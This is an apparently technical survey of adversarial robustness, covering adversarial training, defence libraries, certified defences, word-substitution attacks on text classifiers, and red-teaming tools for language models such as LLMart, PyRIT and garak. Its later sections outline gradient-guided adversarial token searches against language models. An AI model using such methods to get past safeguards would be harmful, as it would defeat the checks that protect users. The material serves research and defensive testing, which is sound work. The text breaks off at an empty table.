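TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. Either it already misclassifies the original input, or it classifies the input correctly but a decision boundary lies within ε. TRADES has a separate term for each:

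> minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the output can change within the budget, and β sets its weight. The attack in the second term searches for the largest disagreement with the model's own prediction, so it also works on unlabelled images. It has to start from a slightly altered image because the disagreement and its gradient are both zero at x.

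Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 5.0 points. Increasing it further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points but raises robust accuracy by only 1.0 point.

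The paper also gives a theoretical example of the trade-off, in which the correct label alternates along a line in intervals of length ε. A perfect classifier then has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that always gives the same answer scores 50% with or without an attack. But in this example a perturbation of up to ε can change the correct label, whereas a small change to a photograph isn't supposed to change its label. The measurements are therefore better evidence of a trade-off for images than the example.

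### Single-step training and its collapse

Training against FGSM needs only two passes per step. Researchers long considered it useless, because the resulting models resisted FGSM and failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work if the attack starts from a random point. They trained CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

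| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

Wong and colleagues call the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of a random start to a shorter average perturbation, because the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. If a feature starts at a random offset between −ε and ε and the attack moves it up by ε, half the time it ends at the edge of the budget. Otherwise it ends somewhere between 0 and ε, which makes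 the average change 0.75ε overall. With a step of 2ε, it always ends at the edge, so the benefit disappears.

The random start isn't enough for larger perturbations. At ε = 16/255, the same paper reports 22.24% robust accuracy for random-start FGSM training and 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps.

The collapse is sudden and hard to notice during training. In one of Pan's runs with plain FGSM training, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data, while FGSM attacks continued to fail. When Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, most of the fall happened between two consecutive saves, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% in that interval. The FGSM and PGD perturbations had similar directions before the collapse and unrelated ones afterwards. FGSM was no longer finding errors, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

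A weak test such as PGD with three steps would have missed the collapse, because it measured a robust accuracy of up to 86% afterward, higher than for the healthy model.

Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which changes slowly and stayed robust throughout the event. If validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than a threshold, the program resets the weights to that average. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, so Pan combines it with loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and altered images close together. On CIFAR-10, half the runs that used those terms without the reset collapsed. None of the four runs that also used the reset collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

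Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare more than twenty training methods on the same network with no extra data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| LIET (single-step) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
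| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods, which use weight averaging, clearly surpass PGD training only when it lacks averaging. With averaging, PGD training is half a point ahead of LIET here, though LIET takes little more than a third of the time. Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best against PGD attacks on validation images, and those weights would predate any collapse.

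### What the libraries provide

Owotogbe and colleagues counted the defences in each tool in January 2026. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has 37, DEEPSEC 13, DeepRobust 12, AdverTorch seven, AdvBox five and CleverHans one. Foolbox, Torchattacks, SecML-Torch and 12 other tools in their catalogue of 28 have none. ART's website lists only 29 defence modules. Its documentation lists some defences once for each framework, which could explain the difference.

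ART's general trainer takes a model and one or more attacks. This code trains a model that already has an ART wrapper:

```python
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.defences.trainer import AdversarialTrainer

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(classifier, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255,
                                  max_iter=10, num_random_init=1)
trainer = AdversarialTrainer(classifier, attack, ratio=1.0)
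trainer.fit(x_train, y_train, batch_size=128, nb_epochs=100)
```

The `ratio` setting is the share of each batch that the trainer replaces with adversarial examples. In version 1.0 it defaults to 0.5, so half of each batch stays clean, unlike in the training that Mądry and colleagues describe. When given several attacks, the trainer uses a different one for each batch.

The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also lists trainers for particular methods. Six of them work only with PyTorch, including those for TRADES, two kinds of certified training, and the fast method of Wong and colleagues.

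DeepRobust has training code for image models, including PGD training and TRADES, along with defences for graph models. AdverTorch provides adversarial training as an example script, so its seven defences are probably its input filters.

The lack of defences in Foolbox and Torchattacks is less of a handicap than the counts suggest, because adversarial training needs only an attack and an ordinary training loop. With Torchattacks it looks like this:

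```python
attack = torchattacks.PGD(net, 8/255, 2/255, 10)  # budget, step size, steps

for images, labels in loader:
    x_adv = attack(images, labels)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(net(x_adv), labels)
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

### Preprocessing and detection

Owotogbe and colleagues counted the defences in all 28 tools and found that a third are preprocessing methods. These methods are popular because they need no retraining, but they have performed poorly.

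Feature squeezing, for instance, rounds each pixel down to one of 2ᵇ levels:

> x ← ⌊x · (2ᵇ − 1)⌋ / (2ᵇ − 1)

With b = 3, pixels of 0.50 and 0.52 both become 3/7, or about 0.43, so the defence removes the difference between them. But 0.57 also becomes 0.43, while 0.58 becomes 0.57. An attacker who knows the levels can therefore turn a change of 0.01 into one of 0.14.

Several defences in ART have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. PixelDefend uses a neural network to make an image more like those in the training data. Zhang and colleagues reproduce results from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which adaptive attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with thermometer encoding and 9% with PixelDefend. JPEG compression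 also failed in Pintor and colleagues' corrected test.

ART 1.0 includes all three, and the current documentation still lists thermometer encoding. Keeping broken defences in a library is useful because researchers need them to reproduce old results and try out new attacks. But someone choosing a defence from the list may not know that it has failed, and ART's count of 37 includes broken defences.

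ART makes such defences easier to test properly. Each preprocessor has a method that supplies its gradient, or an approximation if it has none, so a white-box attack can use gradients that pass through the defence. If the user doesn't attach the preprocessor to the model wrapper, the attack will run on the undefended model.

Version 1.0 also has three detectors of adversarial examples. Two are classifiers, one that examines the input and one that examines the values in one of the network's layers. The third scans for unusual patterns. The classifiers learn from a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, so they may miss attacks that weren't in the mixture. An attacker who knows about a detector can also search for an input that fools both the detector and the model, as Pintor and colleagues did with deep neural rejection. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner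 bypassed ten detection methods.

### Randomised smoothing and other guarantees

A certified defence gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists three such defences: randomised smoothing, interval bounds and DeepZ.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the top class to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other class gets more than p_B, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of:

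> R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the model labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". All the other classes together have 10%, so p_B is at most 0.1 and the formula gives 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. But 90% is an estimate from a sample, so a cautious tester uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 87%, which reduces the radius to 0.28. Even if the model labelled all 1,000 copies "cat", the radius would be only about 0.62, because the tester couldn't rule out from a sample of that size that the model labels a few noisy copies in a thousand differently.

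The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the network on its own, and each prediction in this example takes 1,000 forward passes. Adding more noise can increase the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify, so the network usually has to train on noisy images as well.

Interval bounds compute, without sampling, the range of values that each part of the network could take when the input varies within the budget. The three-feature classifier from the first section has a score of 0.15. A budget of ε = 0.04 gives scores between 0.01 and 0.29, so the answer is certain to remain "positive". With ε = 0.1 the range is −0.20 to 0.50, so there is no guarantee. The range is exact for this linear model, but in a deep network it grows with each layer and often includes values that no real input produces. DeepZ gives tighter ranges by tracking how the values depend on one another.

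### What hardening costs

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained with several perturbation budgets (ε). With ε = 0.03, clean accuracy fell from 83.3% to 70.7%, while accuracy under PGD attack rose from 9.1% to 38.9%. With ε = 0.01, clean accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the data and the task. On census records, clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.1% as Waheed and colleagues increased the budget to 0.1. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model is about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the undefended one, but training it took a very large amount of synthetic data.

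A model can also be robust in one norm and weak in another. Two linear classifiers illustrate this. Both give an input a score of 0.3, and the table shows the smallest change that brings the score to zero:

| Weights | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.200 |

The first classifier is harder to fool in ℓ∞ but easier to fool in the other two norms, so training only for ℓ∞ robustness would select it.

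Training on images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 includes no pixel changes larger than 8/255, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change one colour value by 0.5, about 16 times as much. The certified ℓ2 radius of 0.28 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 1.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, because small changes to all 3,072 values add up.

Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST model, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, still had quite good accuracy with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. But they measured this with PGD, and the later results with Square Attack show that PGD can badly overstate such a model's ℓ2 robustness.

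### Effects on other risks

A defence against adversarial examples may make a model either more or less vulnerable to other attacks. Waheed and colleagues built Amulet, a PyTorch library, to measure these side effects. It covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness.

Waheed and colleagues first tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from the model's outputs. On census data, the attack's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. On face photographs, it rose from 66.8% to 72.4% for race at one perturbation budget and fell slightly for sex. The race figures have standard errors of about three to four points, and they draw no firm conclusion.

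They also suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal, because a copy trained on its answers agreed with it more often as the training budget grew. Their table for this experiment has no figure for copies of undefended models, but a separate experiment in the paper does:

| Data | Undefended | Trained with ε = 0.01 | Trained with ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
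| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW (faces) | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

The comparison is rough because the two experiments' undefended models differ slightly in accuracy. With the smaller budget, copies of adversarially trained models agreed with their originals less often than copies of undefended models did, on all four datasets. The 99.7% agreement for faces may not be due to a strong attack, since that model's own accuracy had dropped to 66%, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same label is easy to copy. The evidence that adversarial training makes models easier to steal is therefore weak.

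The clearest side effect in the Amulet results comes from differentially private training, a privacy defence that limits how much any one training record can influence the model. Waheed and colleagues applied it to a language model whose training data contained a backdoor. With 67 poisoned records out of 67,349, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 poisoned records, the rate was still 98.6%, so testing only one of these amounts would have given a misleading picture of the defence.

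### Testing, retraining and retesting

An attack used to train a model is a poor test of that model's robustness, as the collapse of FGSM training shows. Testers should therefore keep some attacks out of training, just as they do with some images.

1. Measure the original model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at the budget and in the norm that matter for the application.
2. Train with PGD or TRADES. If that is too expensive, use a single-step method with a random start.
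3. After each pass through the data, run PGD with at least ten steps on separate validation images. Keep the weights that do best, and stop or go back to earlier ones if robust accuracy suddenly falls.
4. Retest on new images with attacks that had no part in training or in the choice of weights. For a model trained with PGD, AutoAttack is a good start because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. If the model has a preprocessor or detector, include it in every attack.
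5. Test larger budgets and other norms. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model lost accuracy sharply just beyond the ε it had trained with.
6. Compare clean accuracy with the original model's, for each class as well as overall. If the training data are sensitive, repeat the privacy tests too.
7. If a new attack succeeds, add it to the training and retrain. Then find another attack for the next test, because this one is no longer independent.

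## Attacks on text and language models

An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly, but text consists of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attack on text therefore has to replace, insert or delete whole characters or words, and any of these edits can change the meaning.

Gradients still exist, because a neural network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. HotFlip, an early white-box attack on text, therefore uses the gradient to rank possible replacements. If e_a is the embedding of the current word and e_b that of a replacement, then:

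> change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

This is the same linear approximation that FGSM uses, but swapping a word is a large change to the input, so the estimate may be poor. The attack therefore has to run the model on the best candidates to check them.

Norms are also much less informative for text than for images. The number of changed words is a kind of ℓ0 norm, but turning "a summer's day" into "a winter's day" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable in the way two images can be. It replaces the single budget ε with four kinds of constraint: the new text should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, overlap enough with the original, and not look altered.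 Which of these matter depends on the attacker. For example, a plagiarist needs good grammar, but people who share pirated documents may not care if the text looks altered.

### TextAttack's four components

TextAttack (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a Python library for attacks on language models and text classifiers. It builds each attack from four components. The last column shows the components of TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack.

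| Component | What it does | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Defines success | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Reject unsuitable changes | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence |
| Transformation | Proposes changes | Swap a word for one with a nearby embedding |
| Search method | Decides which changes to try | Most important words first |

The first release included 16 published attacks in this form. Because the attacks share components, a researcher can turn TextFooler into an attack on a translation model by replacing only the goal function. CleverHans, by contrast, has a separate module for each attack.

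### A sentence under attack

TextAttack's examples include the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which a classifier based on Google's language model BERT labels positive with 99% confidence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes how TextFooler attacks such a sentence using only the model's scores. The intermediate numbers below are invented for illustration.

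1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for "positive" falls. Without "perfect" it falls from 0.99 to 0.55, so the word's importance is 0.44. "Performance" gets 0.02 and "actor" 0.01. The attack never replaces common words such as "by" and "the".
2. Take the most important word and collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings. For "perfect", these might include "perfection", "complete", "flawless" and "spotless".
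3. Discard words that are a different part of speech. This removes "perfection".
4. Put each remaining word into the sentence and check that the meaning is close enough to the original.
5. Query the model with the sentences that pass. If any gets a wrong label, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the score most and move on to the next word.

The check in step 4 uses a sentence encoder, a separate network that converts a whole sentence into a vector. The attack compares the vectors u and v of the two sentences by the cosine of the angle between them:

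> similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose the threshold is 0.84:

| Replacement | Similarity | Score for "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.78 | | Fails the meaning check |
| flawless | 0.94 | 0.97 | Label unchanged |
| spotless | 0.90 | 0.00 | Label flips |

In the published example, the model classifies "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence, although a human reader would still call it praise.

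With 50 candidates for each of three words, there are 51³ = 132,651 possible sentences. The greedy search needs at most 156 queries (one for the original, five for the deletions and 150 for the replacements), but it can miss combinations that work.

The meaning check can also fail. One TextFooler example replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic" with "surprisingly sappy" in a film review, which changes the classifier's label from positive to negative. Most readers would agree with the new label, so the model hasn't made a mistake.

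### How OpenAttack differs

OpenAttack comes mainly from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (*OpenAttack*, 2020) found TextAttack's four-part structure unsuitable for attacks that rewrite whole sentences, so they put fewer restrictions on how each attack works. Their library started with 15 attacks, six of which TextAttack lacked at the time.

The 15 attacks cover four levels of access to the model. Four can use gradients, seven use scores, two need only the final label, and two are "blind", meaning that they alter the text without querying the model. In TextAttack's original list, only HotFlip uses gradients.

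Both libraries accept models from any deep-learning framework. TextAttack needs a function that takes text and returns an output, which can be class scores or a translation. OpenAttack has a wrapper with separate functions for gradients, scores and labels, and the user supplies whichever ones the attack needs. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate the wrapper on a sentiment scorer that isn't a neural network. They also list support for Chinese as an advantage over TextAttack, but *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) lists both libraries as supporting English and Chinese.

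The makers of both libraries tested their attacks on BERT with SST-2, a set of film-review sentences:

| Attack | Success in TextAttack | Success in OpenAttack | Words changed in TextAttack | Words changed in OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% | 16.9% | 11% |
| Particle swarm | 91.3% | 82% | 12.9% | 14% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% | 18.9% | |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% | 14.5% | 68% |
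| Genetic algorithm | 46.5% | 36% | 20.7% | 11% |

The two teams used different copies of BERT, and Zeng and colleagues capped each attack at 500 queries, which probably limited the genetic algorithm and particle swarm attacks. The cap can't explain the gap for DeepWordBug, which misspells words and averaged only 22 queries. OpenAttack's version of BAE inserts and replaces words, while TextAttack's only replaces them. As with image attacks, libraries can implement the same named attack differently.

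### How often the altered text is valid

In Jin and colleagues' tests of TextFooler on film reviews, people gave the original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average. Morris and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), below the 4 they required. In 50% of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker also found more errors than in the original.

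They then raised the similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. TextFooler's success against BERT collapsed:

| Reviews | Original success | Success with stricter checks | Original meaning rating | Rating with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
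| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Strict thresholds also reject some valid substitutions, so the low rates probably understate how often a valid adversarial example exists. Even so, most of the original success depended on lenient checks. TextFooler's apparent advantage over an older genetic attack also came from looser constraints. When the same study applied identical constraints to both, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% against 91.1%, although it needed about 40 times as many queries.

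The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine word-substitution attacks from TextAttack, with 378 people judging short reviews. Participants mislabeled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. They correctly labeled 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 55% of those from BAE and CLARE, barely better than guessing between two labels. They also thought 60% of the altered texts looked computer-altered, compared with 21% of the originals.

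In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) traced much of the problem to the lists of replacement words. They examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20% were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence, and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". The classification was automatic, so the exact shares are uncertain. A wrong synonym doesn't always change the text's label. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people still labelled 75% of PWWS's texts correctly.

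Newer attacks can have the same fault. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) fooled a hardened classifier on practically every text in a fact-checking dataset. An automatic measure gave the altered texts an average similarity in meaning of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges, who saw a sample drawn almost entirely from that test, found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attack takes replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. It also uses the same automatic measure to choose its final text, so the measure is a poor independent check.

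Language models can now rewrite text more fluently than these word-swapping programs. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text with 36 kinds of alteration, using six recent language models. Human annotators checked 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. Staying on topic is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, since a rewrite can do so and still say the opposite of the original. But it may be enough here because the correct label depends on who wrote the text, not what it says.

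Anyone who reports a text attack's success rate should therefore have people label a sample of the successful texts, mixed with unaltered ones. If an attack succeeds on 90% of texts and people judge 60% of the successes valid, the rate of valid successes is 54%.

### Why tools for large language models are different

TextAttack and OpenAttack mostly test classifiers, which return one of a few labels. Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, return free text, and many of the strongest are available only as online services. To test such a service, a tool needs only a connector that sends text and receives the answer, so the model's framework doesn't matter, as with black-box attacks on classifiers.

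Success is also harder to define, because there may be no single correct answer. Tools use a rule, such as a search for a forbidden phrase, or ask another model to judge the answer. The judge's mistakes can distort the measured success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of prompts, and the judge flags 90% of the successes but also 5% of the acceptable answers. The measured success rate will be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes will be false.

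Answers also vary from one run to the next. If an attack works once in 100 tries on average, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. The failure may appear only after several turns of conversation, or in an agent's actions, such as sending a file to the wrong person. The tool therefore has to record more than one input and one output.

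Four tools show how differently developers have approached these problems:

| Tool | Maker | Access needed | What counts as a failure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMart | Intel | Weights and gradients | The model produces a chosen output | A prompt |
| PromptBench | Microsoft | Text output | Accuracy falls on questions with known answers | An instruction used for many questions |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Text output | A rule, classifier or language model flags the answer | A prompt or a conversation |
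| garak | NVIDIA | Text output | A detector flags the answer | A model, with a large set of probes |

LLMart is closest to the image libraries. *LLMart* (Cornelius, Arvinte and colleagues) implements attacks as PyTorch optimisers for models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The main attack uses gradients to choose promising token changes, as HotFlip does, then tests many of them in parallel. With eight processors, 600 steps on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took less than ten minutes. LLMart can also change the embeddings directly, which allows small continuous steps, as in image attacks. But no typed text corresponds to the result, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

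PromptBench, which Microsoft has archived, applies attacks such as TextFooler to the instruction that comes before each question. It measures the relative fall in accuracy:

> performance drop = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative drop is 25%. Because the questions have known answers, PromptBench doesn't need another model to judge the responses.

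PyRIT is a toolkit for probing AI systems for harmful behaviour. It has separate components for the system under test, changing the form of a prompt, scoring answers and storing the conversation. A strategy component connects them and can use a second language model to write the next message based on the previous answer. Garak works more like a security scanner. Its probes supply prompts for known kinds of failure, generators connect to the model, and detectors check the answers. PyRIT suits a tester with a particular application and goal, while garak suits a broad first check.

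Researchers also need code that produces comparable results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes existing implementations for language models as fragmented and often buggy, much as Papernot and colleagues had argued for image attacks. Its toolbox combines twelve attacks and seven datasets. Some datasets test whether the model is still useful and whether it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

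### Whether these are adversarial examples

An adversarial image is an input with a known correct answer, altered in a way that shouldn't change that answer. PromptBench fits this description well if its altered instructions keep their meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also fits it well, because it concerns changes that preserve meaning but lead a model to make false statements.

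LLMart's prompts are a less clear case of adversarial examples, but they should count if adversarial patches on images do. LLMart often adds a string of apparently random tokens to a request, which any reader would notice, but a patch is just as conspicuous. The request itself stays the same, and LLMart uses gradients to search for tokens that lead to a wrong output.

Many PyRIT and garak tests don't fit the definition of an adversarial example. A tester may write a prompt from scratch, so there is no original to measure changes against. The "wrong" output may be one that breaks a company's policy, and policies can differ between companies. Some probes test for memorised training data, which NIST classifies as a privacy attack. It is more accurate to call these tests red teaming, the general term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and to keep "adversarial example" for cases where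 a tester alters an input whose correct answer is known.

Tests that use newly written prompts have no equivalent of robust accuracy at a given ε. The failure rate depends on which prompts the tester included, so a model that fails on 3% of garak's prompts may fail on a different share of an attacker's prompts.

### Images given to language models

Vision-language models accept an image together with text and answer in text. The image part of the input is continuous, so the older gradient methods apply directly. An image encoder turns the pixels into embeddings, which the language model processes along with those of the words. For an image x, a question q and a correct answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is:

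> L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

PGD can raise this loss under the same ℓ∞ budget as for an image classifier. With ε = 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image can take up to 17 levels, so an attacker has far more freedom than with a few dozen word swaps. The change is usually too small to alter what a person sees, which mostly avoids the validity problem of text attacks. The perturbed images are adversarial examples in the original sense, even though the model outputs a sentence.

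The image libraries need some adaptation because most of their attacks expect a list of class scores. A tester can ask the model a question with fixed answers, such as which of ten animals the picture shows, and use its score for each answer as a class score. A yes-or-no question has too few answers for AutoAttack's targeted loss. The wrapper around the model must also include any step that resizes or cuts the image before it reaches the encoder.

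Attacking models behind online services again requires black-box or transfer methods. Free-text answers are still hard to score. "A dog on a beach" and "a puppy by the sea" may both be correct, so a higher loss on the first doesn't prove that the model has made a mistake.

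## Use by security teams, test programmes and regulators

A researcher comparing two defences needs to use the same attack, budget and images for both, and usually gives the attack full access to each model. A security team wants to know what an outsider could do to one deployed system. The outsider may see only the predicted label, may pay for every query, and may have to get past other software before reaching the model. But a single success can be enough, so the average result over a test set matters less to the team.

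| | Research use | Security use |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A model | A model and the software around it |
| Access | Often gradients | Whatever an attacker could obtain |
| Limit on the attacker | A budget ε in a chosen norm | Money, queries, and whether the altered input still works |
| Result | Robust accuracy | A working attack and a record of how it was done |
| What the tool needs most | Strong attacks with fixed settings | Connections to live systems, automation and logs |

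### Counterfit

Counterfit began as a set of scripts that Microsoft staff wrote to attack individual AI models. They turned the scripts into a general tool, which Microsoft released as open source in May 2021. The command-line program takes published attacks from other libraries and presents them in the terms used in penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft modelled the workflow on tools such as Metasploit, a standard collection of attacks on ordinary software.

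The user first defines a target, which is a piece of code that sends inputs to a model and returns its predictions. The model can run on a laptop or behind an online service. The user then lists the attacks that suit the target's type of data and runs one of them, or scans the target with many. The README of Microsoft's *Counterfit* shows that the same steps also work from Python:

```python
import counterfit
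import counterfit.targets as targets

target = targets.CreditFraud()
target.load()
attack = counterfit.Counterfit.build_attack(target, "hop_skip_jump")
results = counterfit.Counterfit.run_attack(attack)
```

A Counterfit scan can use each attack's default settings, random settings or the user's own. Counterfit logs the attacks, so a team can repeat a scan after a fix and compare the results. Microsoft reported in 2021 that its red team routinely used the tool against the company's own production services. A scan inherits the default settings and faults of the libraries Counterfit uses, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is secure.

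The first release used ART and TextAttack and offered only evasion attacks. In December, Microsoft (2021) added attacks that copy a model or extract private data from it, and image edits from AugLy, a library for altering images and other media.

The README's lists add up to 82 attacks, the same number that Owotogbe and colleagues give for Counterfit:

| Entries in the README | Number |
|---|---|
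| Attacks on text | 19 |
| Evasion attacks on images | 14 |
| Model extraction, inversion and membership inference on image models | 5 |
| Plain image edits, such as blurring, rotating or adding an emoji | 31 |
| Attacks on tabular data, all of which also appear in the image list | 13 |
| Total | 82 |

Without the repeats, 69 entries remain. Of these, 33 are algorithms that search for an adversarial example, but they don't include FGSM, Square Attack or AutoAttack. The 31 image edits don't search for a model's weak points, but they have some use for a security team because real attackers often use edits of this kind.

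Counterfit no longer seems to be under active development. Owotogbe and colleagues counted 64 commits and seven contributors, recorded no new pull requests (proposed code changes) after 2022, and classified it as inactive in January 2026, although its last commit dates from 2025. The installation instructions still specify Python 3.8, which the Python project stopped supporting in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a security practitioner's account of trying the tool when it was new, describes crashes in some ART attacks and trouble with the order of an image's dimensions.

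When it released PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) said that Counterfit was still useful for traditional models but didn't meet its red team's needs for generative ones.

### GARD and Armory

The largest public programme built on these libraries was DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* page says the programme started because defences worked only against particular attacks, and because researchers measured robustness in simple ways that might have little to do with security. GARD therefore funded work on theory and on broader defences, and tested the defences in scenarios.

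The company Two Six Technologies developed the test bed, called Armory. Most of Armory's attacks come from ART, which GARD also paid to extend. An Armory scenario specifies the task, the attacker's options and the measures of success. In one image scenario, the attacker may use a patch of any shape and position that covers at most 25% of the picture, and testers record accuracy and the computing resources used by the attack and by the defence.

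Armory's documentation includes baseline results that other teams can compare their defences with. *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* covers speech recognition, with added sound at a hundredth of the power of the speech. *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers programs that track several objects through video from a driving simulator, and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* covers programs that track a single object in such video.

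| Task and attack | Measure | Undefended: clean, attacked | With baseline defence: clean, attacked | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
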